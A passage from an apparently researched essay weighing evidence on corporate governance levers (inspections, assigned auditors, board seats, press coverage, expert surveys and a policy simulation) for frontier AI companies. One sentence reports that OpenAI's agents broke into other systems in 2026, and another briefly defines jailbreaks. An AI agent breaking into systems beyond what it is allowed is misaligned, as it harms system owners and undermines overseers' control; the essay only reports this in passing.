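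The differences between managers also look large. Return on assets was about three percentage points higher than expected under a manager at the 75th percentile of the ranking, and about three points lower than expected under one at the 25th. The average return was 16%.

But boards do not hire at random. Suppose a board decides to grow its firm by buying competitors, and hires an executive who did this elsewhere. Once the purchases begin, the executive gets a large fixed effect for acquisitions, even if the firm would have bought the same competitors under any other executive.

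Bertrand and Schoar tested for this by pretending that each manager had joined the second firm three years early. If boards had already changed course, the manager's "style" should have appeared at the second firm before the manager arrived, but it mostly didn't. Each unit of research spending above the expected level at a manager's first firm was associated with 0.65 extra units at the second firm after the manager arrived, but only 0.09 in the years before. The test cannot rule out that a board chose a new course and then waited for the new manager to start it. Bertrand and Schoar wrote that "there is no such thing as a random allocation of top executives to firms" and did not present their estimates as causal.

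In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) studied firms whose chief executives left for reasons unrelated to the firm's strategy. An earlier version, which Small (2011) posted as *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007 and used departures due to death, ill health and, in some parts, ordinary retirement. If managers impose personal styles, a firm's policies should shift after such a departure, because the successor will seldom have the same style. But the firms showed no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, debt or profitability.

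When the departure was not an accident of this kind, policies did change by abnormally large amounts. The changes were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues think that in these cases the new manager causes the change, but that the board foresees it and picks the manager accordingly. They found no sign that managers carry a style from one employer to the next.

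Deaths are a good test of what happens when a chief executive leaves, but a weaker test of what a very different successor would do. The timing of the departure is due to chance, but the board still chooses the successor, and a board that is content with the firm's direction will probably choose someone who keeps to it. The result therefore counts against the idea that firms change with the personalities of their leaders, but it does not show how much an unusual appointment could change.

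Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, also raise doubts about the statistics. They tried to replicate the 2003 results and got generally weaker ones. They then randomly assigned managers to firms where those managers had never worked and reran the analysis. The made-up careers explained the firms' policies about as well as the real ones did. This can happen, for example, when a firm's policies drift slowly. Almost any five-year block then has its own average, and the difference looks like an effect of whichever manager is assigned to those years. The standard significance test doesn't reliably rule out such false effects, and Fee and colleagues also judged that test inappropriate here.

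This evidence is relevant to the second row of predictions in the previous section's last table, about a new chief executive under unchanged pressures. At listed firms, replacing the chief executive seems to change financial policy little unless what the board wants also changes. Replacement therefore looks useful to a board that wants a new direction, but much less useful to a campaigner who only hopes that the next person will be more careful. However, none of the studies measured safety, and a chief executive may have more freedom over a release date than over the firm's level of debt.

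### Advice to managers

Teaching managers new practices may work better than choosing different managers. For *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. The experiment covered 28 plants at 17 firms around Mumbai, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Consultants spent a month diagnosing each plant's problems. They then stayed four more months at the 11 firms in the treatment group and helped introduce 38 practices, such as sorting quality defects by type each day and keeping the factory floor tidy.

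Defects fell by about half and output rose by 9.4%. Productivity rose by about 17% in the first year. Bloom and colleagues had estimated the productivity gain at 11% in their 2011 working paper, so an estimate from 17 firms can change considerably between drafts.

The 17 firms also chose to take part. The consultants telephoned 66 firms, 34 showed interest, and 17 agreed to commit senior managers' time. Those that refused mostly said they needed no help or could not spare about a day a week. The firms that joined looked much like the others in size and management quality, but they may have been more willing to change. The lottery came after this selection, so it gives a fair estimate of the effect of advice only for managers who accept it.

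The Mumbai firms seem not to have adopted the practices earlier because their managers had not heard of some and doubted that others would be profitable. J-PAL estimates the extra profit at about $325,000 per plant per year. The consulting would have cost a firm perhaps $250,000 at commercial rates, so it would have paid for itself within a year. Safety advice to an AI company will work as well only if its managers are equally unaware of the practice and would gain as much from it. Managers at frontier AI companies have heard of risk assessments, and those who do without a thorough one are more likely to be short of time or worried about a rival.

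The same experiment is one of the few to show how long a change in practice lasts. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) revisited the plants nine years later in *Do Management Interventions Last?*. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used significantly more practices than the comparison plants. Managers' departures and directors' lack of time were among the most common reasons for dropping a practice. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study. This suggests that rivals won't necessarily copy a good practice, even a profitable one.

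### Government inspections

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (interval about 8% to 51%). The inspected firms did not lose jobs or sales, and they were no more likely to close.

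Despite its title, the study is not quite a randomised trial, because Levine and colleagues did not know which workplaces had been in the draw, according to a US Department of Labor review. They instead built a comparison group afterwards from uninspected firms in the same industry and region, and subtracted that group's change from the inspected group's, a method called difference-in-differences. Some of the comparison firms may have been drawn for inspection but not visited, because inspectors had some discretion. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, which makes the comparison more credible. The department rated the evidence as moderate.

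Between 2001 and 2010, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 workplaces with unusually high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance. Workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over that year and the next three than those not chosen. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, called the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

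The 3% is the effect of being chosen for inspection, but inspectors visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces. Dividing 3% by 0.8 gives an effect of about 4%, or 0.8 injuries, for each workplace they visited. This estimate is still too low, because inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within the following three years. Dividing 3% by the difference between 80% and 24% gives 5.4%, but this correction is crude because the later visits had less time to work.

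Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, analysed the same programme and estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. The estimated reduction for this one programme is therefore 3%, 4% or 9%, depending on whether the figure is per workplace chosen or per workplace inspected, how it treats later visits, and how many years it covers. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost about $4,250 by the lower estimate per inspection and $1,400 by the higher, excluding whatever the firms spent.

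Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would do the most good. An experiment in India also suggests that targeting matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with an environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than before. When the regulator chose where to inspect, half of the plants got fewer than one visit a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated from a model of the regulator's behaviour that the visits it chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

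The regulator managed this despite having poor information about the plants. A frontier AI regulator could visit every company because there are so few, but it would still have to choose which of the hundreds of training runs, evaluations and internal uses to inspect at each one. Random inspections would mostly find routine work.

### Auditors whom the firm does not choose

The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors, as companies do in most industries, and an audit often cost less than the measurements it required. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues checked the auditors' figures by sending independent engineers to repeat the readings at the same outlets. Under this system, 29% of the auditors' readings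 falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but according to Duflo and colleagues the true share was 59%.

The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
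- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements.
- They rechecked a random 20% of readings without notice.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from better auditors.

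The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings were spread). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for plants far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from an honest report. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

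Duflo and colleagues could not tell which of the four changes mattered, because every treated plant got all of them. When pay for accuracy began, auditors' readings at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those at the other plants. That suggests the pay had a separate effect, but the study did not randomise its timing. Some of the changes probably depend on others. If auditors got a flat fee from a central pool but plants could choose their auditors, a plant could still look for a lenient one. As with the leak and the staff letter, the practical answer is to judge the package as a whole.

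This is the most useful of these studies for AI governance, because the same conflict of interest arises wherever a company can drop an assessor who reports bad news. Outside assessors have begun to work inside AI companies, and the Gujarat results suggest asking who picks them, who pays them, and whether anybody repeats a sample of their tests. But honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because a regulator could act on them. Without such a regulator, honest reports about AI companies might not change what the companies do.

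### Industry codes, shareholder votes, board seats and the press

Researchers have had to study the other interventions without random assignment. American chemical manufacturers set up the Responsible Care programme after the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984. Members of the industry's trade association promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, but in the programme's early years the association did not punish those that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and other chemical firms over several years and found that members improved more slowly.

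Firms chose whether to join, and well-known firms that pollute heavily have more reason to do so, so the programme may not have caused the difference. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a promise works by itself. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some firms will benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others. The AI companies' voluntary promises to the White House had a similar weakness.

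Shareholder resolutions allow a neater design, which compares companies where a resolution barely passed, with say 50.5% of the vote, to companies where it barely failed, with 49.5%. These companies should be nearly alike, since a few investors could have tipped either vote, whereas companies where a resolution wins 80% surely differ from those where it wins 20%, in their owners and probably in their managers. If the companies where it barely passed then do better, the resolution is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity, after the jump in outcomes they look for at the 50% line.

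Flammer (2015), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, applied the close-vote design to resolutions on social and environmental matters at US companies. On the day of the vote, share prices rose by just under 1% more where a resolution narrowly passed than where one narrowly failed. Accounting results later improved too. This is evidence that responsible practices can benefit a company financially, which may help persuade a chief executive. It does not show how much pollution or injury the resolutions prevented. The design also requires close votes, which are rare at companies whose founders hold most of the voting power.

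Germany once required its stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A reform in August 1994 abolished the rule for smaller corporations founded afterwards but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after the reform, which were similar but subject to different rules. The worker seats had no detectable effect on wages, and the companies that had them invested no less, and possibly more.

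One would expect worker directors to affect wages most, so the lack of an effect suggests that a third of the seats gives workers little power. The shareholders' side can still outvote them every time. The study did not cover safety, on which workers and shareholders may disagree less than they do about pay. It also provides no evidence about letters, leaks and resignations, which work through publicity and the threat of losing staff.

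*The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008) examines press coverage of Russian companies that mistreated their minority shareholders between 1999 and 2002, for instance by issuing new shares cheaply to insiders. The investment fund Hermitage lobbied foreign newspapers to write about such cases. Companies were more likely to reverse a decision when the British and American press had covered it.

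Reporters may prefer cases where a company is about to give way, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, the researchers used Hermitage's shareholdings at the start of the period. The fund pushed hardest for stories about companies it owned shares in, so some cases got extra coverage for a reason unrelated to how they would end. The effect of coverage remained. But a fund that lobbies reporters may also lobby managers and officials, and this method can't separate the effect of that lobbying from the effect of the coverage. The coverage seems to have worked partly by damaging the companies' reputations abroad and forcing regulators to act.

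### Why the sizes cannot be ranked

| Lever | Study and design | Outcome | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a different top manager | Bertrand and Schoar: managers followed between firms | Financial policies and results | Over 4 points more variation explained on average, perhaps partly an artefact |
| Chance departure of a chief executive | Fee and colleagues: firms before and after | Financial policies | No abnormal change |
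| Free management consulting | Bloom and colleagues: randomised, 17 firms | Productivity | Up 17% in the first year |
| State safety inspection | Levine and colleagues: random visits, matched comparison group | Injuries | Down 9.4% |
| Federal safety inspection | Arnold Ventures: lottery, 13,251 workplaces | Serious injuries | Down 3% per workplace chosen |
| Twice as many pollution inspections | Duflo and colleagues (2018): randomised | Compliance | Up slightly |
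| Assigned, centrally paid and rechecked auditors | Duflo and colleagues (2013): randomised, 473 plants | False reports of compliance; pollution | Down 80%; down 0.21 standard deviations |
| Industry code without sanctions | King and Lenox: members against non-members | Toxic emissions | Members improved more slowly |
| Shareholder resolution | Flammer: close votes | Share price | Up just under 1% |
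| A third of board seats for workers | Jäger, Schoefer and Heining: firms founded before and after a reform | Wages | None detected |
| Foreign press coverage | Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales: coverage predicted from a fund's holdings | Reversal of abuses | More likely |

The last column alone can't show whether the auditor reform was the most effective, because its percentages measure different things. Comparing an 80% cut in false reports with a 9.4% cut in injuries requires a judgment about how much harm each does. False reports were also very common in Gujarat before the reform, which left room for a cut of 23 percentage points. The same reform could not achieve that in a country where only 5% of reports were false to begin with.

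The figure for managers, by contrast, is a share of variation, so it depends on how much the managers in the sample differed from one another. If every board hired the same cautious sort of person, differences between managers would explain none of the variation, even though managers would make just as many decisions. Lewontin's objection to averages over a particular population applies fully here.

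Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons across studies, because the outcome and the setting stay the same. Inspections of the same kind had three times the effect when the Indian regulator chose whom to inspect as when the choice was random. A result like this shows which version of an intervention to use, so it is more useful to someone designing AI inspections than a comparison between inspectors and shareholders.

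### How far the results carry over to AI companies

The small number of frontier AI companies would weaken even a perfect experiment. Suppose six of them agreed to a trial and a lottery picked three for a new kind of audit. There are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, so even if the audits were useless, the three audited companies would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the three safest. No ranking of the companies could give stronger evidence that the audits worked. With five companies, the chance would be 1 in 10. The Mumbai experiment had only 17 firms, but there are 12,376 ways to choose 11 of them, and Bloom and colleagues also had about 100 weeks of data from each plant.

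AI companies also watch one another, so an intervention at one may affect the rest. This happened on a small scale in Gujarat. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers made surprise checks at some plants still under the old system, and auditors who had just been checked began to report more accurately at such plants. With hundreds of plants, a little spillover does not distort the results much. But if all the AI companies in a comparison group tighten their practices because they expect to be next, the trial will show no effect even though the intervention changed every company's behavior.

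Rare harms are even harder to study. The federal inspection figures imply about 20 serious injuries per workplace over four years, or roughly a quarter of a million in all, and the result still was not statistically significant by the usual standard. If five AI companies each had a 2% chance of a catastrophic accident each year, the chance of no accident in ten years would be about 36%. A law that halved the annual risk would raise that to about 61%. Ten years without an accident would therefore be only weak evidence that the law worked, and an accident would not prove that it had no effect.

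Averages can also hide how much a result depends on a few extreme cases. In Gujarat, a large part of the measured effect came from a handful of very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, so the larger figure is probably the better estimate. Most of the expected harm from AI may lie in a few disasters, and a study that samples only ordinary years could miss it.

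The usual remedy is to measure something more frequent, such as reported incidents or failed safety tests, but these counts can rise even as harm falls. In the pollution experiment, auditors at the treated plants reported more pollution than auditors elsewhere, although the plants were emitting less. Anyone with only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform made pollution worse. A law that makes AI companies report incidents honestly will likewise raise the number of reported incidents, at least at first. Duflo and colleagues avoided the mistake because they could put their own instruments in the outlet pipe and compare the readings with a legal limit. No one has an equally simple instrument for measuring how dangerous an AI model is, or an agreed limit to compare the result with.

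The time these studies take is a serious obstacle for some questions but less of one than it seems for others. The injury studies needed four or five years of data, and the return to Mumbai came after nine. By then an AI company might have replaced its models, its staff and most of its safety procedures several times, so an estimate of any one procedure's effect would be out of date by the time it was available. Findings about incentives should stay relevant for longer, because auditors will still have a reason to please whoever can dismiss them, even after the models and procedures have changed.

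Finally, the successful interventions required little sacrifice from companies. The textile firms made more money, and the inspected workplaces in California had no detectable loss of sales. These results apply better to inexpensive practices at an AI company, such as keeping an honest incident log, than to delaying a model by six months. A machine guard also protects workers regardless of what other factories do, so s was close to 1 for injuries. None of these experiments can therefore show how much of a benefit rival AI companies would undo.

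## Expert rankings and simulated comparisons

Most of the studies from other industries tested one intervention each, and they measured outcomes too different to compare. An expert, however, can rate fifty measures on the same scale in an afternoon, and a computer can score combinations of measures that no government would try. Since 2022, several groups have applied both methods to AI. Their results show only perceived effectiveness, which is how well people expect a measure to work, or how a language model imitating those people rates it.

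### Four surveys from 2022 to 2024

In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, which focuses mainly on effects on the far future. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the 107 who replied rated how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals. This question suits the funder that commissioned the survey, Open Philanthropy, because it is about where money should go next and not just which practices are good. But Rethink Priorities shares the results only on request, and with rules about passing them on, so the ranking is hard to debate in public.

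Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, asked 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what the laboratories should do. On average, the 51 who replied agreed with every statement. All but one (98%) at least somewhat agreed that laboratories should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit models, restrict unsafe uses, and have people attack their models to find faults. These results are useful for drafting a checklist but don't help someone who can adopt only three of the items, because respondents could agree with everything without having to choose between the practices.

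*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, out of 303 invited, on 27 measures. The list began as 37 measures from the literature and was cut after a workshop. Each expert rated every measure against four risks named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors such as power or digital infrastructure; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias. Each also had to pick the ten measures they thought would work best together.

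In the same summer, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round Delphi study with 29 European policymakers, researchers and others for *Governing rapid technological change*. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately over several rounds, usually seeing one another's reasons between rounds so they can revise their answers. The aim is normally agreement, but this study was a Policy Delphi, a variant meant to bring out disagreement. It asked how desirable and how probable each policy was, and the two ratings often differed. For example, experts wanted more participation by citizens but thought it less likely to happen. They agreed most that enforcement would matter more than the wording or scope of the law in keeping European AI rules useful as the technology changes.

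### What the ratings measure

The table lists the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities. For each one, it gives the share of experts who agreed that the measure would effectively reduce risk, in the risk areas with the lowest and highest agreement.

| Measure | Lowest agreement (%) | Highest agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70 | 91 |
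| Risk assessment before deployment | 70 | 86 |
| Whistleblower protection | 66 | 75 |
| Outside assessment of how the company tests its models | 63 | 83 |
| Third-party audit before deployment | 62 | 87 |
| Risk-focused governance structures, such as a board risk committee | 59 | 79 |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51 | 84 |
| Risk thresholds that a third party sets and that trigger a halt | 51 | 78 |

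Almost two-thirds of the experts also put third-party audits among their ten. Incident reporting ranks first in both columns, but the order of the other measures differs between them. Whistleblower protection ranks third by its lowest figure and last by its highest, probably because an employee can report any kind of danger, whereas a filter catches instructions for a pathogen more easily than a slow drift towards bias. Even in a random sample of 76 people, a figure of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten points, and Uuk and colleagues picked their experts deliberately. Most gaps in the table are smaller than that, but comparisons between measures are somewhat more precise because the same people rated every measure.

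The top five measures by lower figure all produce information, while the thresholds, which would stop a model, tie for last. Information reduces harm only if somebody can act on it, as the regulator could in Gujarat. An expert who rated incident reporting highly may have assumed a regulator would respond to the reports.

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to imagine every measure as a legal duty that companies carried out properly under a capable regulator. That keeps the question simple, but the survey therefore ranks practices and doesn't show which interventions would lead companies to adopt them. In the formula effect = p × h × s × d, the instruction removes p, the rise in the chance that a company adopts the practice. It also settles much of s, the share of the benefit that rivals do not undo, since a law would bind them too. That left the experts to judge h, the harm avoided.

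Several participants objected that the effect of the measures depended on large "ifs". If assuming good execution inflated every score by the same amount, the ranking would not change, but some practices depend on good execution more than others. A carelessly kept incident log still records some incidents, while an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may produce false reassurance, as the old system in Gujarat did. Without the assumption, audits could therefore rank much lower.

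The share of experts who agree that a measure would work also differs from the size of the effect they expect. Suppose 90% of experts expect one measure to cut some harm by 5% and the rest expect no effect, while half expect another measure to cut it by 40% and the other half expect no effect. The first measure has 90% agreement and an average expected cut of 4.5%, while the second has 50% agreement and an average expected cut of 20%. A survey like this one therefore tends to favour safe, modest measures over uncertain ones with a large possible benefit.

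Few of the people who would have to carry out the measures took part. Industry made up 7.9% of the sample (six people), compared with 17.2% of those invited, while academics made up 40.8% and nonprofit staff 39.5%. At least 91% of experts considered each measure feasible, but the question was about whether the science was mature enough and left out cost and politics. Including more people from companies might have lowered the ratings, either because they know the practical difficulties or because they don't want the work.

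The list also reflects the models of 2024. Three of the eight measures apply before deployment, but the list includes neither risk assessment before training nor registration of large training runs. A check just before release would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into other systems in 2026.

### Popular practices and doubtful laws

Another panel seems to have taken the opposite view of audits. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study by the research institute RAND. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts assessed 11 kinds of law and policy that might give developers a reason to prevent a catastrophe. They saw the most promise in voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and the least in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards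 and government restrictions on actors.

The two results are compatible. Uuk and colleagues asked whether audits would reduce risk if a law required them and everyone did their job. Romanosky and colleagues asked whether the law itself was desirable and feasible, and their panel thought Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Audits can prevent a lot of harm even if a campaign to make them compulsory would probably fail. But the low chances in Congress don't fully explain the difference, because Romanosky's panel also had doubts about whether most of the options were desirable. The panels also differed in where their members lived, with only about two-fifths of the 2024 sample living in the United States.

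A reader who relied on only one of these studies would give campaigners confident but probably bad advice. The 2024 survey's results support campaigning for compulsory audits, but they do not account for the chance of success. The RAND study's results support voluntary standards, which are easier to secure but may achieve little, as the early record of the American chemical industry's code suggests. RAND's experts might reply that a standard could work better with legal protection for outside researchers, one of the additions that Romanosky and colleagues suggest.

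A survey of 350 foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, casts particular doubt on the assumption of a competent regulator. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. More than 70% considered a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. If the experts are right, the chance of passing a law stays low for years and then jumps. Work on a draft law would then be worth more than its present chances suggest, because legislators who want to act quickly after an accident tend to use whatever text is ready.

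*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies as a group. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Companies that supply computing power and data also received comparatively low ratings.

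This only slightly supports the claim that management matters most. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high rating may mean that an actor ought to act, can act, or causes the harm. Only capability bears directly on which intervention works. They also treated each developer as a single actor, without separating executives from staff or shareholders. An expert could therefore give developers a 5 while believing that only a strike would change what they do.

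### Forecasts and how they turned out

Forecasting how much a measure would change the probability of a particular event avoids some of these problems. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.25% assuming AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

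The experts then added two measures to that scenario. Frontier AI companies would keep their models' weights private and guard against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), and major economies would require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The median estimate fell to 0.4%. Subtracting one median from another suggests that the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added, but this is only a rough guide to what individual experts thought.

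Unlike a rate of agreement, this figure can be compared with a cost. But it covers the two measures together, so it can't be divided between them. The second measure also applies to firms outside the AI industry. Someone worried about engineered epidemics may do more good by lobbying for DNA screening than by trying to change any AI company, and a ranking limited to AI corporate governance would leave out that option.

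Saeri and colleagues made a broader comparison. They asked experts to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, both under business as usual and if organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". With those efforts, the estimated chance fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers or states, and from 18% to 11% for concentration of power.

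Saeri and colleagues point out that larger risks have more room to fall, so proportional reductions are a fairer comparison. The risk from competition fell by 58%, that from dangerous capabilities by 44% and that from concentration of power by 39%. The fall for competition is surprising, because competition is supposed to stop companies from making such efforts. Perhaps the experts thought a race would be easy to restrain, or counted restraint as part of the pragmatic efforts. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of these efforts brief and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The estimates therefore suggest how much governance as a whole might achieve, but they can't be used to rank the levers.

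Nobody can check any of these forecasts yet. A related forecast has been properly tested, though it concerned how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, not governance. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work on virus-related tasks over eight weeks, with the internet alone or with the internet and language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what share of novices 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had predicted would finish all three main tasks.

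| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts implied that the models would raise success by 15 percentage points. The actual difference was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although the groups were too small to establish that superforecasters are generally better at this. Surveys of AI governance choose respondents for their knowledge of the subject, and this result is a reason to include some people chosen for their forecasting record.

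Experts have also been wrong in the other direction, so a simple correction for optimism or alarm wouldn't solve the problem. Most participants in the earlier epidemic study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The same community underestimated what the models could do in a written test and overestimated how much they would help a beginner in the laboratory. AI governance has a similar gap between written procedures that look sound and what staff do with them.

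Nobody appears to have compared an expert ranking of governance measures with their measured effects at AI companies. The laboratory trial suggests this comparison would be worth making. After Parry and colleagues told participants the result and showed them one another's forecasts, the participants' estimates of epidemic risk moved closer together. Before a disclosure law takes effect, a panel could likewise predict how many companies will delay a release because of it, and researchers could later score the prediction against the actual number.

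### Searching two billion combinations

Experts can rate single measures, but there are too many combinations for them to rate every one. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used a computer to search the combinations. They studied three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For political manipulation alone, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, each naming an actor and an action. Each measure can be included or left out, so there are 2³¹ possible sets, or just over two billion.

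The computer scores a set as follows. It starts with three short stories, which a language model wrote, about the harm as it might look in about five years. A language model rewrites each story as if the whole set of measures were in force. A second model, which the researchers had prompted to match ratings by members of the public, scores the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for severity and for magnitude, meaning how many people suffer. The set's final score is:

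F = αM − βC + γD

M is the average fall in harm between the two versions, with 65% of the weight on severity and 35% on magnitude. C is the total cost of the measures. The four researchers set the costs themselves, from 1 (manageable within existing budgets) to 3 (substantial new money), and used 4 for measures that any of them considered unworkable. D is the public's average support for the measures. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ.

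One measure, that news publishers should be transparent about any use of AI in stories, has a cost of 1. The public gave it an average priority of 2.82 out of 3 and an agreement score of 7 out of 7, and its support is the product of the two, 19.74. A second measure, to strengthen digital literacy in schools, has a cost of 3 and support of 18.04. Adding it to the first raises total cost (C) from 1 to 4 and lowers average support (D) from 19.74 to 18.89. The larger set is worse on both cost and support, so it is preferable only if M rises enough to compensate.

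The choice of weights can determine whether a short or a long list scores higher. Before weighting, the program rescales each part so that a random set scores 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. In an invented example, suppose that after rescaling a short list has M = −0.5, C = −2 and D = 2, and a long list has M = 1.5, C = 0 and D = 0.5. With equal weights of a third, the short list wins by 1.17 to 0.67. If harm instead gets half of the weight and the other two parts get a quarter each, the long list wins by 0.88 to 0.75.

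A genetic algorithm searches for high-scoring sets of measures. It starts with a couple of hundred random sets. It then picks pairs, favoring high scorers, swaps parts of each pair to make new sets, and occasionally adds or drops a measure at random. It repeats these last steps until the best score stops improving. The method finds good sets but can't guarantee the best one. Two-thirds of the sets it proposed across all runs were unique.

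The next table gives the average results for the three harms. Its last column combines the published falls in severity and magnitude, weighted 65% and 35%.

| Weight on harm, cost and support | Average number of measures chosen | Fall in harm (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.21 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.10 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.36 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.61 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.53 |
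| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.70 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.70 |

With equal weights, the program recommended a single measure against political manipulation: technology companies should be transparent about how they collect and use data. When only harm counted, one of its lists for sensationalism had 12 measures. The researchers considered four of them unworkable, including a ban on using AI to misrepresent the facts. Equal weights favored short lists largely because the formula added up costs but averaged support, and another reasonable formula might have produced longer ones.

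The three measures in the fourth row reduce harm by about 94% as much as the eleven in the last row. The first few measures may cause most of the reduction, or the language model may write a more positive story whenever a policy is in force, largely regardless of what the policy is. Scoring stories rewritten under an irrelevant policy would help distinguish these explanations.

The method has other weaknesses. Members of the public who rated the stories barely agreed with one another, with an average reliability of 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The scoring model matched their average ratings much better, with correlations of 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for magnitude, but an average of such scattered opinions may not mean much. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived harm and call the work a proof of concept. The rewritten stories also assume that the actors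 carry out every measure, so the simulation, like the 2024 survey, doesn't address how to make them do so.

Even so, the simulation can help narrow a long list, and users must state how much they care about cost before they see the results. A measure that keeps appearing in the final sets under different weights is worth examining more closely. The data transparency measure appeared in 69% of the final sets for political manipulation, partly because it had the most public support, a factor in most of the weightings.

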